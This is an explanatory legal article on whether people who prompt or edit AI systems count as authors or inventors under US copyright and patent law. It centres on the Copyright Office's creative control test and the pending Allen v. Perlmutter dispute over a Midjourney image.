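# Authorship and Ownership of AI-Generated Text: How Copyright and Patent Law Test Human Contribution

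## What the law asks of an author and of an inventor

Copyright and patents are two of the main rights a person can hold in something they have created. Copyright covers works such as novels, songs, photographs and computer code, and lets its holder stop others from copying them. A patent covers an invention, such as a drug or a hinge, and lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling it. In the United States, both rest on one clause of the Constitution, which allows Congress to give "authors and inventors" exclusive rights for a limited time.

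A person can now ask a generative AI program for a story or a chemical compound and receive one in seconds, so courts and agencies must decide whether that person did enough to count as its author or inventor. AI-generated text is text whose wording a model determined, whatever instructions a person gave. An AI-assisted work is any work or invention to which both a person and an AI system contributed. Most of the copyright decisions so far concern pictures, so their reasoning needs some adapting before it can be applied to text.

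### What copyright protects

Copyright in the United States needs no application. Authors own it from the moment they fix the work, on paper or in a saved file, as the law professor Jessica Litman explains in *Authorship Nonsense* (2026). The statute protects "original works of authorship" but defines neither "original" nor "author". Congress left the phrase undefined to keep the standard that judges had already developed, which is why the AI dispute depends so heavily on a few old court opinions.

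An author must normally register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing anyone for infringement, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and many of the disputes over AI began when it refused to register a work. It refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney, and he sued. The government's brief in that case, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), is one of the fullest statements of the Office's position.

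Copyright covers a work's expression, meaning its particular words, images or sounds, and leaves the ideas behind them free for everyone to use. Anyone may write a story about a ferry pilot on her last crossing, even after reading somebody else's, as long as they don't copy its expression. The line between idea and expression is not always easy to find. CRS notes, for instance, that fictional characters sometimes get protection of their own, apart from any sentence in which they appear. The distinction matters a good deal for AI-generated text because the Copyright Office regards a typical prompt as a set of ideas.

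The leading authority on originality is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist published a larger directory covering eleven service areas and asked to license Rural's listings. Rural refused, so Feist copied them without permission. Of Feist's 46,878 listings, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. Despite this clear proof of copying, the Court ruled for Feist.

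Feist won because Rural's white pages contained nothing original. The Court explained that a work is original if its author created it independently, rather than copying it, and it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. Most works meet this standard easily. A work need not be new, so if two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, each holds a copyright in it. But names and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody creates, and alphabetical order is too obvious to count as creative.

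Two further points in *Feist* matter for AI-assisted writing. The Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had granted copyright for the labour of compiling facts, so work alone does not create a copyright. It also held that copyright protects only the parts of a work that are original to the person claiming it. Someone who selects and arranges facts with a little creativity can protect that selection and arrangement, but not the facts, and the Court described the resulting copyright as "thin".

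Lack of creativity is rarely the obstacle to copyright in AI-generated work. Many model-written stories would meet the law's low standard for creativity if a person had written them. The Copyright Office turned Allen down because, in its view, much of the creativity in his work was not his own, and it stated explicitly that a lack of creativity was not the reason.

### Who the author is

The sentence the Office relies on for this comes from a dispute over a sculpture. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington group working against homelessness, planned a modern Nativity scene in which a homeless Black family huddled on a steam grate. It hired a Baltimore sculptor, James Earl Reid, to make the figures. CCNV supplied the concept, the title and the grate. After a CCNV member pointed out that homeless people tend to lie on grates to keep warm, Reid sketched only reclining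 figures. When he proposed suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. The two sides did not discuss copyright before the work was finished, and both then filed for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) that, as a general rule, the author is the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The main exception is the work made for hire, where the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee writes on the job. Reid's client, the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), argued that it had controlled the work closely enough to count as his employer. The Court disagreed because Reid used his own studio and tools and set his own hours, and a client's control over the details does not by itself make a contractor an employee.

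The holding is narrower than the much-quoted sentence suggests, because the Court was deciding what "employee" means. It left open whether CCNV might be a joint author with Reid, which would require that both had intended to merge their contributions into a single whole. *CCNV* is therefore good authority that an idea alone is not enough for authorship, but weaker authority on how far detailed direction can take a person towards it. The case also involved a human sculptor who could be the author if CCNV was not, and there is no such second person when a language model produces the text.

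### The photograph of Oscar Wilde

The other opinion everyone draws on is older, and both sides of the AI dispute think it supports them. In January 1882 Oscar Wilde posed for the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony. A lithographic company then made 85,000 copies of one of the portraits, "Oscar Wilde, No. 18", and Sarony sued. The company replied that Congress could protect only the "writings" of "authors", and that a photograph was neither a writing nor the work of an author. It argued that a photograph is just a chemical record of light reflected from the sitter, and that its whole merit is its accuracy.

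In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court read "writings" in the Constitution to cover more than handwriting, since the first Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790. The term included every form by which an author gives "visible expression" to the ideas in his mind. An author, in the Court's definition, is an "originator" or "maker", the person to whom a thing "owes its origin".

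The Court was more cautious about the objection that a camera is only a machine. It said this might well be true of an ordinary photograph, and on that question "we decide nothing". Sarony won because the trial court had found that he posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted on Wilde's face. Through these acts he gave visible form to his own mental conception.

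Allen infers from this that a person can still be the author of a picture when a machine does the physical work of making it. The Copyright Office agrees, but points to the findings that Sarony himself fixed the elements that made the picture what it was. In the Office's view, nothing in Allen's account of his prompts compares with posing a sitter or arranging the drapery. Allen's side also cites a law review article for the claim that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. If so, the Court in the founding case on photography recognized a man who mostly gave directions as the author. The Office correctly replies that the Court never considered this and accepted the findings as they stood.

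An English decision of 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*, which the U.S. Supreme Court cited with approval, is if anything closer to prompting. The owners of a London photographic business arranged for a group portrait of the Australian cricket team, sent an employee to take it, and registered themselves as its authors. They lost because the author was the employee who took the negative. In a passage that the copyright scholar Peter Jaszi quotes, one judge imagined a proprietor who orders a picture of a lady with a dog at her feet and a flower in one hand, perhaps by letter from a hundred miles away. The proprietor has the idea but is not the author. Yet the same judge identified the "effective cause" of the picture as whoever "superintended the arrangement", and a writer who takes a model through dozens of corrections might argue that this describes their role.

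Lower courts have since treated ordinary photographs generously, and Adian observes in *Merging Photography's Copyright* (2022) that their reading of *Burrow-Giles* has made nearly every litigated photograph copyrightable. This gives Allen's side its most practical argument, that it is odd to protect a casual snapshot but not an image made with hundreds of prompts. The Copyright Office answers with *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a 2008 decision of the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Colorado court hearing Allen's case. The judges in *Meshwerks* treated photographs as protected only to the extent that they reflect the photographer's own decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting.

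### What a patent protects, and why the inventor's name matters

To get a patent, an applicant must file a description of the invention, and an examiner checks, among other things, whether it is new and not obvious. The patent office then grants or refuses the patent. In the United States, a patent generally expires twenty years after filing. Independent creation protects the second poet in *Feist* but generally does not protect a second inventor, who can infringe a patent without having heard of it.

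A patent's claims define what it covers. They are numbered sentences at the end of the document, and each lists the features, or "limitations", that a thing must have to be covered. For example, if a claim describes a railing with a top rail, vertical cables and a bar that holds the cables apart, a railing without the bar falls outside the claim's literal words. Inventorship also depends on the claims. It is based on who thought of the thing claimed, so an idea left out of the claims does not count.

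Patent law calls that act of thinking conception. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses the courts' definition, which is forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The inventor needs a particular solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Carrying it out is called reduction to practice, which means either making the invention and showing that it works or describing it fully in a patent application.

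Patent law therefore treats the person who conceives an invention as its inventor, while copyright law generally treats the person who puts an idea into expression as the author. Someone who has a complete machine in mind can have a workshop build it and still be its inventor, but under the general rule in *CCNV*, a person who gives a novelist a complete plot to write up is not the author of the novel.

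Leaving an inventor off a patent can invalidate it. In 2013 the owner of Fortress Iron, which sells fences and railings, had an idea for a new railing and worked it out with the help of two employees of a Chinese supplier, as the law firm Schwabe recounts in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026). The patents did not name one of the inventors. When Fortress sued a competitor, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held the patents invalid, and Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the lawsuit failed because of the omission. Under the statute, such an error does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct it. The court reasoned that the patent is invalid if correction is impossible, in a passage that appears in IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor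 Invalidates Patent* (2026). Copyright law is often less strict. For example, the Copyright Office offered to register Allen's own alterations to the picture if he would give up his claim to the rest.

### How a prompt becomes text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to estimate which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. The model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the ferry left the", for example, "dock" might get a high probability and "piano" one close to zero. The software picks one token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. A 600-word story takes roughly 800 such steps. The prompt and any earlier instructions still in the conversation shift the probabilities at every step, but the user does not pick the tokens, and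 the same prompt sent twice will usually produce two different stories. The Copyright Office gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the user sets the subject and style but the model determines the rhymes, the words of each line and the structure.

### Three questions and one story

Arguments about AI and authorship often mix up three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether a machine can be an author or an inventor. US courts have said no, for copyright most directly in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The second is how much a person must contribute to be the author of something made with a machine. That is the issue in Allen's case, which was still pending when CRS updated its survey on 17 November 2026. The third is who owns the result. Authors often transfer their rights, and Litman points out that a transfer takes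 effect only if the author signs it in writing. Employers own much of what other people write, and a study that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *CCNV* put works for hire at about 40 percent of US registrations in 1955. But a contract can only transfer a copyright that exists, so ownership depends on whether a person contributed enough to be an author.

Suppose a writer wants a 600-word story about a ferry pilot's last crossing and produces it in one of four ways.

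1. The writer types a one-line prompt asking for such a story and keeps what the model returns.
2. The writer composes a long prompt that lays down the characters, the order of the scenes, the narrator's voice and the mood, and then gives forty rounds of instructions, such as making the second paragraph colder or cutting the dog. None of the words in the story is the writer's own typing.
3. The writer drafts the whole story alone and asks the model to polish it. The model smooths sentences and replaces some words.
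4. The writer starts from a story that the model has produced, rewrites a third of it by hand, and puts the remaining passages in a new order.

In principle, all four could end with the same 600 words, and a reader could not tell from the page how the writer had worked. *Burrow-Giles* already required the person who sues to show this. No official in 1884 examined a work's originality before copyright attached, so the Court thought it all the more important that a supposed author prove the "thought, and conception" behind it.

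## The view that a person must control the wording

The U.S. Copyright Office tests authorship by creative control, meaning how far the person determined the expressive elements of the output. In a story, those elements are mostly the words, along with features such as the structure. The test comes from the Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), a policy statement for people who want to register works containing AI-generated material. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a report that drew on more than 10,000 public comments, defends the test at greater length.

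In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then the head of the Copyright Office, asked whether the computer behind a work was merely "an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", such as literary expression. The Office still starts with that question. It treats an artist who edits a picture in Photoshop, or a guitarist who uses an effects pedal, as the author because that person "actually formed" the result. The phrase comes, through *Burrow-Giles*, from the English case about the cricket team's portrait. A judge in that case also credited whoever "superintended the arrangement", so the phrase's history supports the Office's view less than its wording does.

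### When AI is only a tool

Some commenters worried that a strict test would endanger long-standing uses of computers, such as removing a crowd from a film shot or finding errors in code. The U.S. Copyright Office reassured them that people who use AI to assist their own creativity keep the copyright in the result, and that the analysis changes only where the system makes expressive choices in their place. The analysis therefore depends on how people use a program, not on which program they use.

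A writer can therefore ask a model for ideas or an outline, write the story herself and own the copyright, because she has consulted the output without incorporating it. The outline is a harder case than the Copyright Office suggests, because a writer who closely follows the model's order of scenes has arguably incorporated part of its output, even though she wrote every word.

Commenters also count copy-editing as an assisting use. Correcting a misspelt word fits that category easily, but a model that replaces a flat sentence with a vivid one has made an expressive choice. The Office doesn't say how many such choices a model can make before its use no longer counts as assistance.

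### Why a prompt counts as an idea

The guidance's example of a poem in the style of Shakespeare illustrates the argument simply. The user chose the subject and style, which are ideas, and the system produced the rhymes and wording, which are expression. The user therefore contributed only the part of the poem that copyright does not protect.

The U.S. Copyright Office compares such a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. The client says what the picture should show, and the artist works out how to show it. The Office can therefore draw on disputes between clients and the people they hired, and it cites several in both the 2025 report and its brief against Allen.

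*S.O.S. v. Payday* is the closest of these cases to AI-generated text because it concerned computer code. A woman acted as the link between her company and a team of programmers. She told them what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort the data, but she wrote no code and knew no programming language. In 1989, a federal appeals court held that she was not an author, reasoning that someone who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk it is stored on. A person who describes an app to a coding model today plays much the same role as she did.

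A year later, in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron*, another appeals court also held that a home builder was not an author of the drawings for a house, even though he had given the contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The sketch was not enough because the contractor still had to turn it into architectural plans.

Directing someone else's work could be enough for authorship in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991). Andrien had collected maps and taken them to a printing firm to make a composite. Under his direction, the printer adjusted the scales, relettered the street names and marked diving sites. The court concluded that Andrien could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. But it required the other party's part to be "rote or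 mechanical transcription". By this standard, a novelist who dictates a book to a typist is its author, and the same should hold if she dictates it to speech-recognition software.

Together these cases give the U.S. Copyright Office its best argument. Suppose a writer sends forty rounds of notes to a human ghostwriter, who produces the ferry story. Unless the ghostwriter is an employee, the ghostwriter is the author, and the notes are ideas. It would be strange if the same notes became expression merely because the writer sent them to a language model instead. The Office adds that a client can supervise a human artist and understand what the artist is doing, so a person who prompts a model has, if anything, a weaker claim than the client.

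In these cases, though, as in *CCNV*, the work still had a human author after the court rejected the client's claim. If a court rejects the claim of the person who prompts a model, the text has no human author. An appeals court accepted a similar result in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, where it denied copyright to a wildflower garden because the garden owed its form to nature. But no judge in the commission cases had to consider leaving a work without an author, so those cases are weaker authority for that result than for the point about ideas.

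### How much control the Office asks for

Allen and others object that artists have always used accidents. Jackson Pollock could not know where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera can't know when an animal will walk past. The Office accepts this, but its test is the degree of human control, not whether the author could predict the outcome. In its account, Pollock still chose the colours, the number of layers and the position of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The photographer set the angle and the exposure. Someone who prompts a model for the Shakespeare poem makes no comparable choices about its rhymes.

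To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt contained dozens of words about lighting and focus, but it did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system supplied them. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper.

The Office limits its conclusion that prompts alone are not enough for authorship to the "current generally available technology" of January 2025. It accepts that prompts might one day control the output closely enough for the machine's part to become mechanical, as the printer's was in *Andrien*. Technical progress could also weaken the user's claim. Some systems already rewrite a prompt internally before acting on it, and the Office thinks this adds another layer of machine choices between the user's request and the output.

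### Why effort does not count

Allen entered at least 624 prompts, which he regards as evidence of authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the number irrelevant because the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine in *Feist*. In its brief, the Office compares him to an art collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, which doesn't make the collector the painter.

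The Office argues that Allen's hundreds of attempts count against him, because a person who controls the result should not need that many to get something acceptable. On this view, each new prompt produces another result by chance, and the user's role is to recognize a good one. Allen's side replies that an author may adopt an accidental result, and cites a 1951 opinion in which a court suggested that an engraver could claim a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. The Office answers that the engraver in that example made the variation himself. The law professor Daniel Gervais makes a similar point about a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The shopper did not make the picture, even if it matches his idea perfectly.

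In discussing effort, the Office quotes the *Meshwerks* court's statement that in assessing originality "we look only at the final product, not the process". Yet the creative control test is entirely about process, since two identical stories can get different answers depending on who chose the words. The Office's position is consistent only if *Meshwerks* is about whether a work is creative enough, while the control test is about whose creativity it was. That reading is sensible, but it means *Meshwerks* establishes only that hard work can't substitute for authorship, and can't settle whether a long series of prompts amounts to authorship.

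The dice comparison also fits text less well than it fits Allen's images. The Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and it expressly excluded from its analysis newer image models that let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. Because a language model works from the whole conversation, a request for a colder second paragraph can leave the rest of the story unchanged, which is closer to editing than to rolling the dice again.

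The Office answers this case better in a footnote to its 2023 guidance. It acknowledges that follow-up instructions may give a user greater influence over the text, but says that the technology still determines how to carry them out. When the writer asks for "colder" text, for example, the model chooses the words.

### The prompted stories

The one-line prompt for a story about a ferry pilot (version 1) is easy to judge. It specified only a subject and a length, so under the Office's test nobody owns copyright in the story.

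In version 2, the Office would treat the forty rounds of instructions as ideas, for the reason just given. The long prompt before them is a harder case. The Office accepts that copyright can protect a sufficiently creative prompt, but it considers the output's copyright status a separate question.

That separation is clear for pictures, because the description is in words and the output is an image. Several commenters relied on this difference, arguing that somebody has to interpret words to turn them into a picture or a song. The argument largely fails when the prompt and the output are both prose. If the writer's outline was detailed enough to be protected by copyright itself, and a reader could recognize its characters and sequence of events in the finished story, then the story contains some of the writer's expression, even if it keeps none of the outline's sentences.

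Gervais, who generally agrees with the Office, allowed for exceptional cases in which a detailed prompt contains creative choices that are directly perceptible in the output. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, also thought such cases possible but rare. So the writer of version 2 has no claim to the wording and perhaps a thin claim to the plot. The original prompt, not the forty corrections, would be the useful evidence for the claim to the plot.

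### A draft that goes into the model

The U.S. Copyright Office is more generous when a person gives the system their own creative material to work on, which the Office calls an expressive input. The leading example is *Rose Enigma*, by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from the head and uploaded the drawing to an image generator with a prompt asking for a photorealistic young cyborg woman. The Office could still see in the output the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, and the arrangement of the stems and the four leaves.

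The Office registered the work in March 2023. Kashtanova had given up any claim to the non-human expression, such as the realistic depth of the lips and rosebuds and the background lighting. A note limits the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is clearly perceptible and separable from the rest.

*SURYAST* also began with a human-made picture, a photograph that the applicant put into an AI painting app with an instruction to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board refused to register the result in December 2023, finding that the applicant had too little creative control over how the app generated it. The Office later distinguished it from *Rose Enigma* on the ground that the output did not clearly show the original photograph. India's copyright office had registered the same picture in 2020, with the AI app as co-author, but issued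 a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

A person who supplies their own work as input provides more than a description of what they want. According to the *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, the Office was persuaded that starting from a person's own work leaves a limited range of foreseeable results, whereas a prompt alone starts from an unknown point.

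The Office also mentions a written example, in which someone uploads a first-person story and has the system convert it to the third person. Most of the original sentences would survive with small grammatical changes, so this is at least as strong a case as *Rose Enigma*. A translation into French is a weaker case because none of the writer's words remain, though the order of events, the dialogue and the imagery probably do. If the writer submits a rough paragraph and asks for a retelling in another author's style, and only the premise survives, the result looks like *SURYAST*.

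The wording of the *Rose Enigma* registration is hard to apply to prose. A viewer can point to a leaf in the picture and say that Kashtanova drew it, but in a paragraph that a model has polished, the writer's words and the model's can alternate within a single sentence. If "unaltered" meant that only words the model left unchanged could count, a machine translation would contain no human authorship.

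In practice, the writer loses less than this suggests, because they already owned copyright in the English draft before a model translated it. A stranger who copies the French version without permission also copies the draft's plot and dialogue. But the writer has no separate claim to the model's choice of French words.

The writer therefore has copyright in at least part of version 3, in which the writer drafted the whole ferry story and the model smoothed it. If the model changed only spelling and punctuation, that counts as assistance, and the writer has copyright in the whole story. If it rewrote many sentences, the writer has copyright in whatever parts of the draft a reader can still find in the result, and should exclude the model's contribution when registering. In either case, someone who reprinted the whole story would be taking the writer's expression.

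### Changes after the model has finished

A person can also get copyright by creatively selecting and arranging AI-generated material, as the Copyright Office accepted for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, or by modifying the material enough for the changes to be original. The copyright covers only the person's own contribution, not the underlying AI-generated material.

This is slightly at odds with the Office's view of prompts. Midjourney lets users select a region of an image and regenerate only that region with a new prompt, and the Office says that such tools, "unlike prompts alone", can let a person control where individual creative elements go. A footnote mentions ChatGPT's canvas, where a writer can edit the text directly or highlight a passage for the model to work on. The model still produces the new passage, though. If choosing a region and prompting again can count towards authorship,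 the writer of version 2, who repeatedly singled out the second paragraph, might reasonably ask why the same request doesn't count in an ordinary chat window. The Office leaves this to be decided case by case. It could reply that the writer controls where the changes go, which supports a claim to the arrangement but not to the new words.

### Registrations and supporters

Using AI does not disqualify a work from registration. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office reported that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. By January 2026, according to its brief, it had granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI. These totals are small next to the half a million applications the Office receives each year. They also don't show how much of each work the registration covers, since a novel with one AI-generated illustration counts the same as a heavily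 edited chatbot story.

Most commenters agreed that a simple prompt does not make its user an author. They included ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, and Universal Music Group, which compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to be a co-owner. Both have a commercial reason to oppose copyright protection for AI-generated music, which competes with their own. That reason applies less well to Adobe, which sells generative AI tools but told the Office that a prompt is an idea and that the AI's expression of it is not copyrightable.

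Scholars are divided. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, supplied several of the arguments the Office adopted, including the claim that picking one output is not a creative act. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that the philosophy behind copyright rules out protection for the output of generative AI. But the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should be the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception.

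### Whether the Copyright Act contains this test

Allen's most direct attack is on the test's legal basis. The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" and does not require creative control. He accuses the Office of inventing a standard and turning Kaminstein's 1965 "musings" into law.

The objection became more serious in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Copyright Office's opinion on the meaning of "author" therefore does not bind a judge.

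The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the standard is not new, because Kaminstein only restated in plain terms what the courts had long required. The Office believes that Allen loses whether an author is defined as the "originator," as in *Burrow-Giles*, or as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression," as in *CCNV*. It also replies that *Loper Bright* concerns the interpretation of statutes, whereas this refusal applied a settled standard to the facts of one application. Courts still review such decisions leniently and overturn them only if they are arbitrary or lack substantial evidence.

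The first reply is mostly convincing. *CCNV* can fairly be read to make authorship depend on who determined the expression, and because Congress left "authorship" undefined, any test has to come from outside the text of the statute. But the Office goes too far when it concludes that an author must both "conceive and execute" the expressive elements. Andrien did not execute his map, and the Office itself agrees that an author need not physically create the work.

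The second reply works for only part of the dispute. A court has good reason to respect the Office's findings about how Midjourney handled a prompt in 2022, because that is a question of fact. But whether a person who shapes a work through hundreds of instructions can be an "author" at all depends on what the word means. On that question the Office cites older decisions, including one from 1983 that deferred to its expertise even "in the interpretation of the law". That deference is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*.

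## The view that directing and refining the output is enough

Jason Allen thinks that a person who directs an AI system closely, and keeps refining its output until it matches what they had in mind, is the author of the result. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he is asking a federal court in Colorado to agree. Courts in Shenzhen and Beijing have already accepted versions of this view, one of them in a case about text.

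### How Allen made the picture

In his *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024), Allen says he began by imagining women in Victorian dresses and space helmets singing opera on a grand stage, with a large round window onto the world outside. He described the scene to Midjourney, which returned four candidate pictures about a minute later. He checked which parts of the description had taken effect, then reworded, added or deleted phrases and tried again, 624 times in all. He estimates that this took more than 114 hours, allowing ten minutes to review each set of four.

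The U.S. Copyright Office says he also used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which takes one picture from a set and makes four more with a similar style and composition. He picked one, enlarged it, fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The finished picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won the top prize for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

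Allen applied to register the picture in September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from news coverage of his prize and asked to see his prompts. He refused, and sent only a general description of what they covered, such as subject, genre, tone, colours and composition. Allen says he refused because the examiner had no standard for judging prompts and might dismiss them as ideas. He also says that showing them would be like explaining a magic trick, which always seems less impressive afterwards. The Office refused registration in December 2022, then rejected two requests for reconsideration in June and September 2023. Allen sued a year later.

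Allen may have weakened his case by keeping his prompts secret. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the material the agency had, so the judge must decide how far the prompts controlled the picture without reading any of them.

Losing the registration has also had practical effects. Allen says that an Etsy seller offers unauthorized reproductions and that a man in Australia put the whole picture into his own work. The man wrote on Facebook that it was not theft because Allen never had any rights in the picture.

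### The camera

Allen mainly compares his work to photography. Besides drawing the point about machines from *Burrow-Giles*, he notes that photographers take hundreds of frames and throw away all but one, which he thinks is much like what he did with his prompts.

Allen cites the Copyright Act in support, quoting it as protecting works fixed in any medium "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". He leaves out that the Act is referring to media from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate a work with a machine's aid. A film therefore qualifies even though people need a projector to watch it. The phrase describes how an audience gets access to a work, not how the author made it, so it gives his argument little support, though it doesn't count against it.

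The U.S. Copyright Office answers, as it did with *Meshwerks*, that photographers own only what they decided. It also cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), which held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church against a blue sky. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.*, another court observed that a photographer can't claim originality in his subject's face, torso and hands. Allen never said he specified the number of people in his picture, their particular dresses or where the light came from, so on this reasoning he can't own those features.

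This is a good answer to someone who claims copyright in everything in a picture, but a weaker reason to deny Allen any copyright in the Midjourney image. The photographers in those cases could still claim whatever they had decided for themselves, so the camera cases alone suggest that Allen might have a narrow copyright. To deny him even that, the Office also has to show that everything he decided was an idea, and for that it relies on the disputes between clients and the people they hired.

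The comparison with discarded frames also assumes that Allen was the author of every set of pictures Midjourney gave him, which is the point in dispute. A photographer who takes three hundred frames of a wedding is the author of each one, whichever she keeps, because she chose where to stand and when to press the button.

The comparison with photography is even looser for a writer, because a photographer can usually see the scene before taking the picture, while someone prompting a language model finds out what it will write only by reading the output. This difference matters less as the work goes on, because by the fortieth round of corrections the writer has read the earlier drafts and knows fairly well what text there is to change.

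### The low standard and the prize

Allen also relies on the low standard for originality in *Feist*, under which even a slight amount of creativity is enough. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued in his motion that nobody could call his picture "garden variety", since it "literally won a state art competition".

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that it doesn't consider artistic merit when it examines a work, and it never refused the picture for lack of creativity. Allen can hardly object, because in his own complaint he accuses the Office of letting improper factors influence its decision and cites the rule that examiners must not consider a work's aesthetic value. The prize doesn't show who made the choices that impressed the judges.

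Allen also argues that the Office should not consider how he worked. He cites *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*, in which the Supreme Court said that what matters is how people perceive a design, not how or why somebody designed it. If that applied here, examiners could not ask for prompts. But *Star Athletica* dealt with when the decoration on a useful object, in that case a cheerleading uniform, can have copyright. Nobody disputed that people had designed the uniforms. The principle also can't help a court decide who wrote a text, since the text itself doesn't show who wrote it.

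### Accidents

Third, Allen argues that copyright has always protected lucky results. He told the court that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone" of creative work (quoted in IPWatchdog), and he relied on *Harney* for the idea that a photographer can own a picture whose timing was pure chance.

*Harney* is a poor case to cite for this. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the judges expressly said the case did not involve an unusual moment caught by luck. The Office adds that the random elements in Allen's picture were not why it refused him registration. It sees the randomness as evidence of how much of the picture came from Midjourney, since one prompt can produce pictures that differ in subject, composition, lighting and colour.

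Allen differs from a lucky photographer, but only in degree. Luck usually affects one part of a photograph, while it could have affected nearly all of Allen's picture. Neither side offers a way to measure how much luck is too much, and it would be hard to measure without the prompts anyway.

### Steering towards an imagined result

The best argument in the complaint gets less space than the comparison with a camera. Allen says that if Midjourney had learned from different pictures and produced different results, he would have kept revising his prompts until he got what he wanted. The 624 prompts are therefore evidence of intention and not just of effort. On this account, he controlled the picture by correcting the output each time it departed from what he intended.

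Many people reach a precise result through repeated correction, as a potter does, or someone tuning a guitar by ear. This is a serious reply to the Office's claim that a person with real control would not need hundreds of attempts.

Allen's own evidence only partly fits this view. His lawyer told the Office that Allen accepted the chosen picture because he was "aesthetically attracted to it" and because it was "similar to what he intended". A picture that is only similar could contain many details he never had in mind. His account of the original vision also shifts a little, from women wearing space helmets to women "with orbs for heads". If he was working towards a goal, it was a general idea rather than a specific picture.

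The U.S. Copyright Office also overstates its case. It says that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and start again, but its own description of the variations feature suggests otherwise. Someone who picks one image out of four, receives four more like it and picks again is building on their earlier choices. Whether a series of choices among machine-made images amounts to authorship is a separate dispute.

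Allen also compares himself to a film director and Midjourney to a cameraman who keeps getting the shot wrong. He notes that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue is only 148, and says a director would most likely have replaced such a cameraman. The comparison probably hurts him, because a director doesn't seem to control a cameraman who needs 624 attempts. We also can't learn much from the film industry about who would be the author of a film without contracts, because studios usually employ the crew or have them sign agreements that make their contributions works made for hire.

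### What the Colorado court may decide

The case is before Judge William J. Martinez, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The law firm McBrayer, which tracks such cases, expected a ruling by the end of September 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Another firm, Bilzin Sumberg (2026), wrote in August that how much human involvement an author needs was still unsettled.

The ruling may not settle whether directing and refining the output is enough. The U.S. Copyright Office has a fallback argument that would let it win even if Allen were the author of part of the Midjourney image. Its rules require applicants to exclude any significant material they did not create, and Allen refused to exclude anything. The judge could uphold the refusal to register on that ground and say very little about prompts. The Office also argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the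 application back for reconsideration, not order registration.

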